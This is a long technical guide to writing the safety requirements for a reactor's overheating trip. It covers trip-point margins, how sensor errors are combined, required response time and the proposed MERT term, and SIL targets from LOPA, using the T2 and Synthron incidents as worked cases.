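Adding up all of a sensor's errors assumes that each is at its worst, in the same direction, at the same moment, which is very unlikely if the errors are random and independent. Engineers therefore combine such errors using the root sum of squares, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. In Arnholt's example, the seven errors add up to 51.8 psi, but their root sum of squares is 31.4 psi. Most of that comes from a cautious allowance of 27.5 psi for the sensor's surroundings. Eliminating the other six errors would reduce the total by only about 4 psi, so the first step toward a smaller total is to find out how much the surroundings affect the sensor.

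Errors with a common source need different treatment. Technicians measure a sensor's drift by comparing it with a test instrument, so an error in the test instrument also affects their estimate of the drift. Reagan and colleagues add these two together before squaring. Suppose the chemical reactor's sensor has an accuracy of 1 °C and drifts by up to 1 °C between calibrations, the test thermometer is accurate to 0.4 °C, and the electronics contribute another 1 °C. The total is:

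*√(1.0² + (1.0 + 0.4)² + 1.0²) ≈ 2.0 °C*

A bias goes outside the square root because it always shifts the reading in the same direction, and we can't expect anything to cancel it. If residue on the thermowell made the sensor read 1.5 °C low, the error to subtract would be 3.5 °C. Technicians can remove a bias by calibration if they know its size. If they don't know its direction, Arnholt adds it in whichever direction is worse.

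Over a long period, a sensor's drift can add up or partly cancel out. NRC describes a debate over a sensor that the manufacturer says may drift by 0.25% of its span in six months but that has to run for 24 months between calibrations. Multiplying by four gives 1%, while the root sum of squares of the four periods gives 0.5%. On a sensor with a span of 200 °C, the difference is 1 °C. Arnholt uses the root sum of squares, which is reasonable if the sensor drifts randomly, but a sensor that drifts steadily in one direction will drift by the full 1%. Calibration records can show which kind of drift a sensor has.

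The 2018 standard requires each random error estimate to cover the true error with 95% probability at 95% confidence. The confidence level reflects the limited number of instruments that engineers have data for. If there are too few instruments for a statistical estimate, engineers have to use a bounding value and document why.

Even a good 95% estimate of sensor error leaves out about one error in 20, and half of those are on the dangerous side. If the reactor's trip point were at the upper limit of 111 °C and every demand were as fast as the worst case, sensor error alone would defeat the function on about one demand in 40, which is too often for SIL 2. With a trip point of 100 °C, the sensor would have to read more than 13 °C too low to defeat the function, which would mean it was broken rather than slightly inaccurate.

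The choice of method hardly matters when the acceptable range is this wide. Adding all the reactor's errors would give 3.4 °C and narrow the range to between about 93 and 110 °C, which still contains 100 °C. Even Arnholt's setpoint would still be acceptable if the errors were simply added. Combining errors statistically becomes worthwhile when the range is so narrow that a few degrees determine whether the plant can run.

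### When no trip point is acceptable

Suppose the owner wants to make a new product that heats the reactor by 18 °C a minute when the cooling fails. In 100 seconds the temperature rises by 30 °C, so the trip point can't be higher than 88 °C. But it still can't be lower than 92 °C without stopping normal production. The specifier has to change something else:

| Change | Highest trip point | Lowest trip point |
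|---|---|---|
| none | 88 °C | 92 °C |
| logic solver and valve take 5 seconds instead of 10 | 89.5 °C | 92 °C |
| sensor error is 1 °C instead of 2 °C | 89 °C | 91 °C |
| sensor lag is 10 seconds instead of 30 | 94 °C | 92 °C |
| feed runs at half the rate | 103 °C | 92 °C |

A faster valve doesn't solve the problem. A thinner thermowell would help more by reducing the lag, provided it was strong enough for the vessel, but it would leave a range of only 2 °C. Halving the feed rate works much better because it halves the temperature rise during every part of the delay. The designers could also switch the measured variable to cooling-water flow, but this would have the gaps in coverage described above.

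T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Florida, had almost no range between its operating temperature and the hazard. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* reports that the plant routinely ran a reaction up to about 190 °C, although its solvent decomposes at about 200 °C in the presence of strong bases. With the example reactor's allowances, the trip point could be no higher than about 191 °C and no lower than 192 °C, so no setting would meet both limits. When the cooling failed, the reaction ran away and the vents could not relieve the pressure. The Roundtable cites a general rule of staying at least 100 °C below the temperature at which such a reaction starts, which would have kept T2 at or below about 100 °C.

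Sometimes the range is empty only because short disturbances overlap with the start of real accidents. For this case, Gould proposes two trip points. The lower one starts a timer, which gives the control system a chance to recover, and the higher one trips the plant at once. This suits systems that take a long time to restart. It is safe only if the calculation still works without any help from the control system, a condition Gould also sets. In the original reactor, each minute on the timer would use up 4 °C of the margin.

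Acting too early can also violate the safety analysis. NuScale, a developer of small nuclear reactors, has an upper analytical limit of 552 inches and a lower one of 540 inches for the falling water level that triggers emergency cooling. A trip point in the middle leaves 6 inches for error on each side. If the error could be more than 6 inches in both directions, no trip point would be acceptable.

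### Keep the calculation with the number

The function's data sheet should give the limit of 120 °C, the rate of rise and the 100 seconds alongside the trip point of 100 °C. Without them, an engineer who later wants to raise the trip point to 115 °C can't tell that this is too high.

A trip point copied from the alarm list also has no basis. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) shows that as a level rises, an alarm usually prompts the operator first, then the safety system trips, and finally a mechanical device acts. An alarm at 92 °C would give the reactor's operators two minutes before the trip. The Kenexis handbook counts an operator's response in so short a time as protection only if it is a drilled action that needs no diagnosis. If someone copied 92 °C into the trip field, the operators would lose those two minutes, and the trip point would have no margin above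 normal disturbances.

The trip point in the documents may also differ from the one in the plant. NRC reports that nuclear operators found conflicts between their calibration procedures and engineering calculations when they introduced formal setpoint programmes. A proof test can catch such a mismatch if technicians bring the sensor itself to the trip point, for example in a heated bath. Feeding a simulated signal into the logic solver would miss an error in the sensor.

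Suppose the bath has to reach 103 °C before the reactor's function trips. The vessel is still protected, but the sensor's error exceeds the assumed 2 °C, and technicians should find out why before they put the sensor back into service. Under the standard, a small estimate of normal error is preferable for this check, because a large one could hide a deteriorating sensor. When calculating the trip point, however, a large estimate is the cautious choice.

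A change in the process can make a correct trip point wrong, even if the trip point stays the same. At Synthron, a US manufacturer of paint additives, managers scaled up a recipe to fill a slightly larger order and put all the additional monomer, the reactive ingredient, into the initial charge. This more than doubled the rate of heat release and exceeded the capacity of the condenser that cooled the reactor. The resulting explosion, which the CSB investigated, killed one worker and injured 14.

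If a new recipe doubled the example reactor's rate of rise to 8 °C a minute, the highest acceptable trip point would fall to about 105 °C, and the existing trip point of 100 °C would still be low enough. At 12 °C a minute, the highest acceptable trip point would be 98 °C, and the existing trip would come too late. At Synthron, a lower trip point on the feed would not have helped, because the extra monomer was in the reactor from the start.

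## Set the required response time

The specification needs a maximum time, in numbers, for the reactor's function to close the feed valve once the reading reaches 100 °C. Without that limit, a valve that closed after the vessel had burst would still meet the specification.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 limits the response time to the process safety time, a term that earlier editions did not define. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) describes it as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. It depends only on the process, so a faster valve doesn't change it.

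### Why twelve minutes is the wrong figure

For the reactor, timing starts when the cooling pump stops. The temperature does not change for the first two minutes, because some water keeps moving and the cooling jacket is still cold. The temperature then rises by 4 °C a minute.

| Time after the pump stops | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 min | temperature starts to rise from 80 °C |
| 7 min | contents reach 100 °C |
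| 7 min 30 s | sensor reads 100 °C and the function starts to act |
| 7 min 40 s | feed valve is fully closed |
| 8 min 40 s | temperature stops rising, at about 107 °C |
| 12 min | contents would have reached 120 °C without the function |

The process safety time is 12 minutes, but the reading is below the trip point for more than half of that time, during which the logic solver does not act.

The definition is correct, and it has a note that designers should allow for process lags. The mistake is to compare the 12 minutes with the response time of the equipment alone. Cenosco's *Verifying SIF Response Time*, a page from a software handbook, describes a program that adds up the longest response times of the sensor, logic solver and final element, and shows a green tick if the total is less than the process safety time. If someone entered 12 minutes as the reactor's process safety time, equipment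 that took five minutes would get a green tick, but the vessel would burst 30 seconds before the valve closed.

The program's check is useful if the user enters a shorter time than the standard's process safety time, and some engineers do use the term that way. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from the trip point to the hazard, partly because nobody may know exactly when the initiating event began. Gould keeps the standard's meaning but divides the process safety time into the time to trip and the available response time. Car makers call a similar interval the "fault tolerant time interval", according to Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*.

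Counting from the trip point also leaves out the delay before the temperature starts to rise, which doesn't affect how quickly the equipment must respond. Suppose the cooling control valve closes suddenly, and the temperature starts to rise after 30 seconds instead of two minutes. The process safety time falls to 10.5 minutes, but the time from the 100 °C reading to the burst is still 4.5 minutes.

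### The committee's new term

In a Kenexis episode recorded on 20 January 2025, Ed Marszal said that the IEC 61511 committee planned to base the requirement on a new term, maximum equipment response time (MERT). In his example, a reactor much like this one, MERT runs from when the thermowell is hot enough to trip the function until the vessel exceeds its maximum allowable pressure.

No published edition contains the term yet. Marszal thought the new edition might come out in 2026, but IEC was still selling the 2016 text in February 2026, and no committee draft of the next edition appears to be public. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the definitions in the parent standard, IEC 61508, lists new terms for software tools and artificial intelligence among its main changes, but none for response time. The name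 also varies. Kenexis' *Determining Process Safety Time (now MERT) Focus on Fired Heater Applications*, a webinar page, expands the abbreviation as "maximum event response time".

Until the committee publishes a definition, the specifier should state where the clock starts and stops. *IS/IEC 61511-2* gave an example in its 2003 guidance: close a named valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a named vessel reaches 100 bar. The end point should match the safe state. In another example from the guidance, it may be enough to reduce the steam to a heater to less than 10% of its flow within one minute, without closing the valve completely. The reactor's clock stops when the feed is below 0.5% of the normal rate.

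### Work out the time left for the equipment

When the sensor reads 100 °C, 270 seconds remain before the vessel bursts. The equipment cannot use all of them, because two allowances from the trip point calculation still apply: 60 seconds of continued reaction, and 2 °C of sensor error, which is worth 30 seconds at 4 °C a minute. The calculation in seconds is:

*process safety time − time to trip − continued rise − measurement error = 720 − 450 − 60 − 30 = 180*

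The reactor's maximum equipment response time should be 180 seconds. Marszal's spoken description, taken literally, would give 270 seconds, but a valve that took that long would close just as the vessel burst. The equipment needs only 10 seconds, and the other 170 are the same margin as the 11 °C left over from the trip point calculation, expressed as time.

This result is very sensitive to the rate of rise. If the rate is *r* degrees per second, the time left for the equipment is:

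*(120 − 100 − 2)/r − 30 − 60*

The 30 seconds are the sensor's lag, and the 60 seconds are the continued rise.

| Rate of rise | Time left for the equipment |
|---|---|
| 4 °C a minute | 180 seconds |
| 6 °C a minute | 90 seconds |
| 8 °C a minute | 45 seconds |
| 12 °C a minute | none |

Doubling the rate from 4 to 8 °C a minute cuts the available time by three-quarters, because the two fixed delays stay the same.

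According to the Kenexis webinar page, engineers often calculate such times to a tenth of a second from assumptions that could make the answer wrong by orders of magnitude. Companies also tend to give the job to instrument engineers, although it requires knowledge of how heat and material build up in the process. Marszal prefers to set a round limit that the response must not exceed. For the reactor, a limit of 30 seconds would be safe for rates up to 9 °C a minute, more than twice the expected rate, so the exact rate would not matter. A dynamic simulation like Gould's is worth the effort when the equipment would take most of the available time to respond.

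### Half the process safety time

A common rule of thumb is that the function should respond within half the process safety time. Under the standard's definition of process safety time, this would allow the reactor's function 360 seconds, twice the time available. If it took that long, the valve would finish closing 13.5 minutes after the pump stopped, which is 90 seconds too late.

Lowering the trip point would not make the rule work. The function would have to trip at 88 °C for 360 seconds to be enough, but a trip point below 92 °C could stop production when nothing is wrong.

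The rule is safe for this reactor if the engineer uses Dearden's definition. The contents reach 100 °C five minutes before they would reach 120 °C, and half of that time is 150 seconds. Subtracting the thermowell's 30-second lag leaves 120 seconds for the equipment, which is less than the 180 seconds available. Two engineers who apply the rule with different definitions could therefore get limits for this reactor that differ by a factor of three, and only one of those limits is safe.

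Marszal sees no need for halving, because the function only has to respond faster than the maximum equipment response time. He is right about the reactor, where the calculation already allows for measurement error and the continuing reaction. A calculation that leaves these out does need a margin, but half may be too much or too little.

### Give each supplier a separate limit

The reactor's ten seconds follow Marszal's usual split. Each limit needs its own start and end so that no delay falls between two suppliers.

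| Component | Limit | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensor | 1 second | sensing element inside the thermowell reaches 100 °C | signal to the logic solver shows 100 °C |
| logic solver | 1 second | signal shows 100 °C | current to the solenoid stops |
| valve | 8 seconds | current stops | feed is below 0.5% of the normal rate |

Suppliers cannot work from the total, and they may use "response time" to mean a different interval. ManualsLib's *Configuring the safety program*, a copy of a Siemens manual, defines it as the time from the detection of an input signal to the change in the output signal. A logic solver supplier could therefore meet a promised response time of ten seconds while the whole function took 19.

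The valve is allotted most of the response time because it has to move. Marszal's rule of thumb is one second per inch of valve size, so eight seconds would suit a valve of up to about 8 inches. Gould gives typical times of half a second to two seconds per inch, depending on the actuator, so an 8-inch valve could take up to 16 seconds. Stopping the feed pump instead might be even slower, since motors can take from several seconds to minutes to run down. Marszal says sensors and logic solvers typically need only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each, so one second is generous for both.

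Settings in the software can use up that allowance. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a forum answer, attributes delay to filters on the input and output signals, the time the controller takes to read its inputs and run its program, and timers that programmers add to ignore noise. Communication between controllers adds delay if the function uses several. A five-second noise timer would take five times the logic solver's limit. That would be acceptable for the reactor but not for a compressor that needs protection within two seconds.

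The designer should add up the longest times the components can take. A logic solver that reads its inputs at intervals responds more slowly if the signal changes just after a reading than if it changes just before one. Analog Devices warns against combining response times by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as engineers do with random measurement errors. The reactor's three delays follow one another, so a long one cannot cancel another. Combining them this way would give 8.1 seconds, which is less than the equipment takes when it works exactly as specified.

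### Measure the time and watch it grow

To time the logic solver and valve, a technician can feed in a signal of 100 °C and measure how long the valve takes to close. It is important to time the valve's first movement, because a valve that has stood open for a year may stick before it moves, and the test will miss the delay if the technician moves the valve beforehand. A test in an empty pipe can also give too short a time if the valve closes more slowly against the pressure of the feed.

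The simulated signal bypasses the thermowell, which accounts for 30 of the 40 seconds between the contents reaching 100 °C and the valve closing. Testing the thermowell takes more work. With the vessel empty, technicians could move the thermowell, with the sensor inside, from a stirred bath at 80 °C to one at 120 °C. If the thermowell responds as a simple lag, the time the reading takes to cover 63% of the change, reaching about 105 °C, equals the time by which it trails a steadily rising temperature. Gould gives a typical range of 5 to 40 seconds for thermowells, so a measured value is much better than an assumed one.

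Response times also grow with age. Residue can make a valve stick or insulate a thermowell, and Dearden points out that worn seals can slow a valve even in a clean process. He sees the margin between the response time and the limit as an allowance for this growth over the mission time, by which he means the years until technicians restore the equipment to as-new condition. His exponential model is:

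*response time after M years = response time when new × e^(GM/100)*

*G* is the annual growth in per cent. Over ten years, the half rule implies growth of about 7% a year, which Dearden finds disconcertingly high for a well-designed function. Lacking anything better, he suggests 0.5% for equipment that should not slow down, 2% for valves and sensors in clean service, and 7% as a starting value where residue is likely.

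If response times grew 7% a year, the reactor's valve would take 16 seconds after ten years instead of 8, and the thermowell's lag would grow from 30 seconds to 60. The reactor would still have more than two minutes to spare. At the same rate, a compressor function that took 1.5 of its 2 available seconds when new would exceed the limit after about four years.

Dearden recommends replacing the design times with measured ones once the function is installed, and comparing each later test with the growth expected by the end of the mission time. Suppose the valve closes in 8.0 seconds at first and in 9.2 seconds a year later. Its closing time is growing by ln(9.2/8.0), or about 14% a year, so it will reach 16 seconds after five years instead of ten. The slowdown does not endanger the vessel, but it gives technicians a reason to look for residue before the valve seizes. Where growth is hard to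 predict, Dearden suggests testing after 3, 6 and 12 months and lengthening the interval if the results are good.

### When a person is part of the response

Suppose the reactor had no automatic trip, and an alarm at 100 °C prompted an operator to press a button that closed the valve. The equipment would still need ten seconds, leaving the operator at most 170 seconds to notice the alarm, decide that it was real and press the button. An operator at the control desk who had practised this could do it in time, but probably not if they first sent a colleague to check the pump.

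An alarm on the cooling-water flow would give the operator far longer to respond. It would sound within seconds of the pump stopping, leaving more than ten minutes to start a spare pump or close the feed valve. However, it would miss overheating from any other cause, which is why flow was ruled out as the trip variable. The flow alarm is therefore best used alongside the automatic temperature trip, where it can prevent some demands on the trip.

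The standard's committee has long disputed whether a manual response can count as a safety instrumented function. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal says it can't, because the loop has to be automatic. But the 2003 edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, allows human action as part of a SIS, provided the SRS states how available and reliable the operator's action is and the performance calculations include it.

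That condition is hard to meet. Primatech reports that the 2016 edition calls for a human reliability analysis if anyone claims more than a tenfold risk reduction for an operator's action. With 0.2 demands a year and an operator who failed to act on one in ten of them, the reactor vessel would burst about once in 50 years, even if the valve never failed.

The calculation is hardly necessary for fast functions, because nobody can read an alarm and respond within the second or two available to protect a compressor, or approve each action of an AI agent that works faster than a person can read. If the specification relies on an operator, plant staff should time the response in unannounced drills, including at night and with other alarms sounding, and use the longest time they measure.

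## Set the target failure probability and the integrity level

The specification now states what the reactor's function must do and how quickly. It also has to state how often the function may fail to act. The standards divide both failure measures, the PFD and the hourly frequency of dangerous failures, into the same four levels:

| SIL | PFD, low demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, high demand or continuous |
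|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reduction is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The per-demand and per-hour scales agree at about one demand a year. If a function faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in a hundred, it lets through 0.01 accidents a year, or about 10⁻⁶ an hour, since a year has nearly 10⁴ hours.

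### Work out the target for the reactor

The target failure probability comes from the layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The team multiplies the frequency of each cause by the failure probabilities of all the other safeguards, adds up the results, and compares the total with the accident frequency that the company will tolerate. The safety function has to provide the risk reduction still needed to reach that frequency.

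Suppose the reactor also has a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at high pressure and vents the vessel into a catch tank. It fails once in 100 demands. Lundteigen notes that a purely mechanical device like this gets no SIL, but LOPA still counts its protection. The company tolerates one burst in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year.

| Cause | Frequency per year | Control system fails to help | Relief device fails | Bursts per year without the trip |
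|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooling pump stops | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| cooling control valve fails closed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| total | 0.2 | | | 0.002 |

The control system gets no credit because it cannot restore the cooling in either case. The required PFD is therefore:

*tolerable frequency / (demand rate × PFD of relief device) = 10⁻⁵ / (0.2 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻³*

This is a risk reduction of 200, which falls in SIL 2.

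Without the relief device, the function would need a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, companies should avoid SIL 4 where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain, and should consider a safer process or additional safeguards instead. The team should count the relief device only if someone has calculated that it can vent this reaction, because the vents at T2 Laboratories could not relieve the runaway there.

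### Who decides what is tolerable

The company that owns the plant has to choose the tolerable frequency, here 10⁻⁵, within whatever limits the law and the regulator set, because the standards do not provide one. IEC's 2025 draft of the general part of IEC 61508 does not specify a SIL for any function or prescribe how to determine one.

British practice leaves room for judgment in setting the target. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes how companies use the criteria HSE published in 2001. HSE regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These figures are not law, although industry has accepted them for many years. HSE has also said that its limits for nuclear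 risk need not apply in exactly the same form to other industries.

HSE's limits cover all the hazards a person faces, so a company cannot use them directly as the target for one event. If a burst would certainly kill a particular worker, and that worker faces ten hazards of the same size, a target of 10⁻⁵ a year for each gives a total risk of 10⁻⁴ a year, a tenth of the intolerable level. Similarly, according to Lundteigen, the Norwegian offshore industry often allows the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and is typically ten times stricter about each event that could cause it.

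Accidents that could kill many people need a separate limit. HSE considers an accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if it happens more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document for major-hazard sites, extended this limit to other death tolls by requiring an accident ten times as deadly to be ten times as rare.

Confusing the risk to one person with the risk to a group can produce the wrong SIL. Suppose four operators take turns beside the reactor, so that one of them is always there. Each is present a quarter of the time and has a quarter of the risk, but every burst kills someone. If an analyst multiplied the burst frequency by a quarter and compared the result with 10⁻⁵, the required PFD would be 0.02, or SIL 1. Someone would then die about once in 25,000 years instead of once in 100,000. Stanley and colleagues list this kind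 of confusion among the common mistakes they have seen, and cite an HSE review that found LOPA targets were generally poorly justified.

In Britain, a company that meets the target may still have to reduce the risk further. If the risk is between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, the company must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost of adding more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The withdrawn HSE guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies should spend up to ten times the benefit.

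For the reactor, a function ten times as reliable would prevent about 0.00018 bursts over 20 years. If a burst killed one person, preventing those deaths would be worth about £300, so even with the factor of ten the company would have to spend only £3,000. If a burst killed 50 people, it would have to spend up to about £150,000, which could pay for a second valve. A full calculation would also include the lost reactor and the clean-up.

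### Check a design against the target

The reactor's function has no spare devices, so its PFD is about λT/2, as derived earlier. In the proposed design, the sensor, logic solver and valve together have a hidden dangerous failure rate λ of 1.51 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. With yearly tests, the PFD is:

*1.51 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻³*

| Test interval | PFD | Level | Bursts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
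| 2 years | 1.3 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 year | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 months | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Yearly testing puts the function in the SIL 2 band, but the vessel would burst about a third more often than the company tolerates. Testing every six months meets the target. Testing every nine months would barely meet it, with no margin for error in the failure rate.

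If the specification said only "SIL 2", the design with yearly tests would comply, and so would a design with a PFD just below 10⁻², which would allow twice the tolerable frequency. The 2003 edition requires the calculated PFD to meet the target in the SRS, and it allows the whole SIL band as the target if the team chose the level by a qualitative method. The reactor's team calculated a number, so the entry should be "SIL 2, with a PFD of at most 5 × 10⁻³".

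The function's PFD includes every component. Three devices that each have a PFD of 4 × 10⁻³ are individually within the SIL 2 band, but together they would fail on 1.2% of demands, which is SIL 1. Knowing which component contributes most also helps technicians decide what to test more often. If the valve accounts for 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of the reactor's failure rate, they can test it every six months and everything else once a year, which gives a PFD of 4.0 × 10⁻³ and still meets the target.

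### Shared failures and bypasses

A second valve in the feed line would lower the PFD, but common cause failures limit the benefit, as they do with the two cooling pumps. NTNU's *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* gives the PFD of two identical, independent components as (λT)²/3. With yearly tests, one valve has a PFD of 5.3 × 10⁻³, and an independent pair would have a PFD of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. If 5% of failures disable both valves, those failures alone contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

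Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, separates the root cause of a common cause failure from the coupling factor, which is the reason the failure affects more than one device. If two pressure sensors both read wrongly because their shared calibration procedure contains an error, the error is the root cause and the shared procedure is the coupling factor. Correcting the procedure removes only this error, while having different people calibrate the sensors by different methods would also protect against errors nobody has found yet. IEC is adding requirements on common cause failures to the hardware part of the next edition of IEC 61508.

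Common causes can also make separate safeguards fail together. The reactor's LOPA multiplies the PFDs of the trip and the relief device, which at the target PFD gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that both fail. But they may fail together if sticky residue coats the thermowell and clogs the relief device. If this disabled both for just one ten-thousandth of the time, the vessel would burst from this cause alone at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, twice the tolerable total. A mechanical relief device is still a better second safeguard than another electronic trip because it needs no power or software. But it touches the same chemical as the sensor, and the 2003 edition suggests asking whether the same plugging could affect relief valves and sensors.

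The timing of tests also matters, because hidden failures are most likely just before a test. If technicians test the trip and the relief device on the same day each year, both are least reliable at the same time, and the burst frequency can be up to a third higher than the multiplication gives. Testing them six months apart avoids this.

Bypasses add time when everyone knows that the function is unavailable. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, count this downtime separately from hidden failures, so a PFD calculated with λT/2 leaves it out. For the reactor, suppose each proof test requires an eight-hour bypass while feed is entering the vessel, with no substitute protection:

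| Test interval | Hidden failures | Bypass | Total probability of being unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 months | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 months | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 month | 0.6 × 10⁻³ | 11.0 × 10⁻³ | 11.5 × 10⁻³ |

Testing every six months now misses the target, and testing monthly is worse than testing yearly. Even the best interval, between four and five months, barely meets the target. Testing would be much better done while the vessel is empty, when no demand can occur and the bypass therefore adds no risk.

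A forgotten bypass is more serious. Leaving the function bypassed for two weeks in a year would alone make it unavailable 3.8% of the time, nearly eight times the target. The 2003 edition requires a key lock or password on bypass switches, and an alarm or operating procedure to alert the operator. The SRS should also limit how long a bypass may last, because the PFD calculation cannot include an unspecified duration.

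### What the level adds to the number

Besides a range of PFDs, each level has its own rules for how the designers work. Lundteigen reproduces some of those in IEC 61508:

| Requirement | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| device faults that each part must survive, low demand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| rigour of project management and design records | low | low | medium | high |
| systematic or automatic checks for error-prone code | no recommendation | no recommendation | highly recommended | highly recommended |

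The first row gives the minimum redundancy under one of the two methods in IEC 61508, the one that requires extensive failure data from operation. The other method also considers a device's complexity and the proportion of its failures that are safe or detected. Lundteigen describes such minimums as "brake pads" on trust in the PFD calculation, since an optimistic failure rate can make a single valve seem sufficient. A SIL 3 function with one valve and a calculated PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would meet its numerical target but still need a second valve under the method in the table.

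Suppliers turn the requirements into rules for their own equipment. Under the safety manual for one ABB controller, engineers may program with function block diagrams up to SIL 3, but may use sequential function charts, which describe a process step by step, only up to SIL 2. The manual also restricts the permitted languages. In SIL applications, engineers may not use loops in the controller's text-based language.

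At every integrity level, the people who design, operate and maintain a SIF need suitable training, and an independent team must assess the system before start-up. Lundteigen estimates that this assessment takes one or two people a few days to prepare, plus one or two days on site. The team checks a sample of the main documents, including the LOPA and the SRS, and looks for anything that was missed. For SIL 4, the 2003 edition also calls for high competence from everyone involved, from specification to maintenance.

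### Claiming a target that nobody has measured

These requirements are mainly meant to prevent systematic failures, such as a programming error or an undersized actuator. IEC states in the 2025 draft that the probability of such failures cannot in general be quantified. It still lets a company claim that a function has achieved its target failure measure if the company has met all the standard's requirements. For the reactor, the company would then claim a PFD of at most 5 × 10⁻³, even though the calculated 3.3 × 10⁻³ covers only hardware failures.

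The draft also does not allow a target below 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, for a single system. A single system can contain several redundant channels, so the limit still applies after adding a third and fourth valve. The two cooling pumps described earlier had a calculated failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per trip if fully independent, which is one-twentieth of the limit. IEC says that simple systems may be able to do better, but considers these figures the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. A company that needs a lower probability has to divide the risk reduction between separate systems.

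Meeting the requirements does not establish that systematic failures at SIL 2 add less than 1.7 × 10⁻³ to the reactor's calculated PFD, as the claim implies. IEC says the requirements are based on experience and practical judgement. They may well make mistakes rarer, but meeting them does not measure a failure rate. The contribution from systematic failures could be large. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the most influential contributor to failures in operation, but manufacturers leave them out of their published rates. In earlier slides, Lundteigen (2007) asked why engineers should deliberately exclude some contributions from a PFD that they want to compare with a requirement.

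At SIL 4, the 2003 edition requires more than following the prescribed methods. The company must also demonstrate by analysis and testing that the function meets its target, or have extensive operating experience with the components and enough data on their failures. This extra condition implies that following the prescribed methods is not sufficient evidence of a failure probability.

One argument for the standard is that nobody could measure the reactor's PFD before start-up. Even if the function responded correctly to every real demand, confirming the target with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years at 0.2 demands a year. Companies could claim almost nothing for a new plant if they had to measure it first, and relying on the hardware calculation alone would mean treating systematic failures as impossible. The 2003 edition gives a more modest reason for using numbers: they provide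 an objective target for comparing designs. A design with a PFD of 3 × 10⁻³ is probably better than one with 3 × 10⁻², even if both figures are too optimistic.

This defence justifies using the target to choose a design, but not treating the claim as an estimate of how often the vessel will burst. The claim is better supported when the devices and methods have a long record in similar plants, and when the company checks its assumptions after start-up, as the standards require. Lundteigen recommends recalculating the PFD at regular intervals from the failures that staff find. These counts should include systematic faults unless someone has completely eliminated the cause.

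Suppose the company has 200 valves of the same type as the reactor's. At the assumed rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, proof tests should reveal about two failures a year. If they reveal six, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six or more would occur in only about 2% of years at that rate. The observed rate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which raises the reactor's PFD to 8.2 × 10⁻³ with six-monthly tests. Testing every three months would lower the PFD to 4.1 × 10⁻³ and meet the target again, but the valves would fail just as often. The company should also find out why they fail and consider replacing them.

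Proof tests would not reveal a wrong trip point in the SRS, however, so even the recalculated PFD leaves out that kind of mistake.

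## Limit the rate of spurious trips

The target PFD limits how often the reactor's function fails to act. The function can also act without a demand, for example when the solenoid burns out and the spring closes the feed valve. IEC 61508 classes this as a safe failure because it leaves the reactor in the safe state. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) points out that IEC 61511 still requires the SRS to set a maximum spurious trip rate for each SIF.

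### Why a safe trip needs a limit

Ye gives three reasons to limit spurious trips. Each trip reduces production, each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake, and frequent trips make operators distrust the function, so they may bypass it. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) adds that spurious trips also put stress on equipment.

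Bypassing the function can push its probability of failure on demand (PFD) above the target. Suppose the reactor trips needlessly once every two years, and each time staff run it with the function bypassed for two days while they look for the cause. That averages one day a year without protection, which adds 2.7 × 10⁻³ to the PFD. With six-monthly tests, hidden failures already contribute 3.3 × 10⁻³. The total of 6.0 × 10⁻³ exceeds the target of 5 × 10⁻³.

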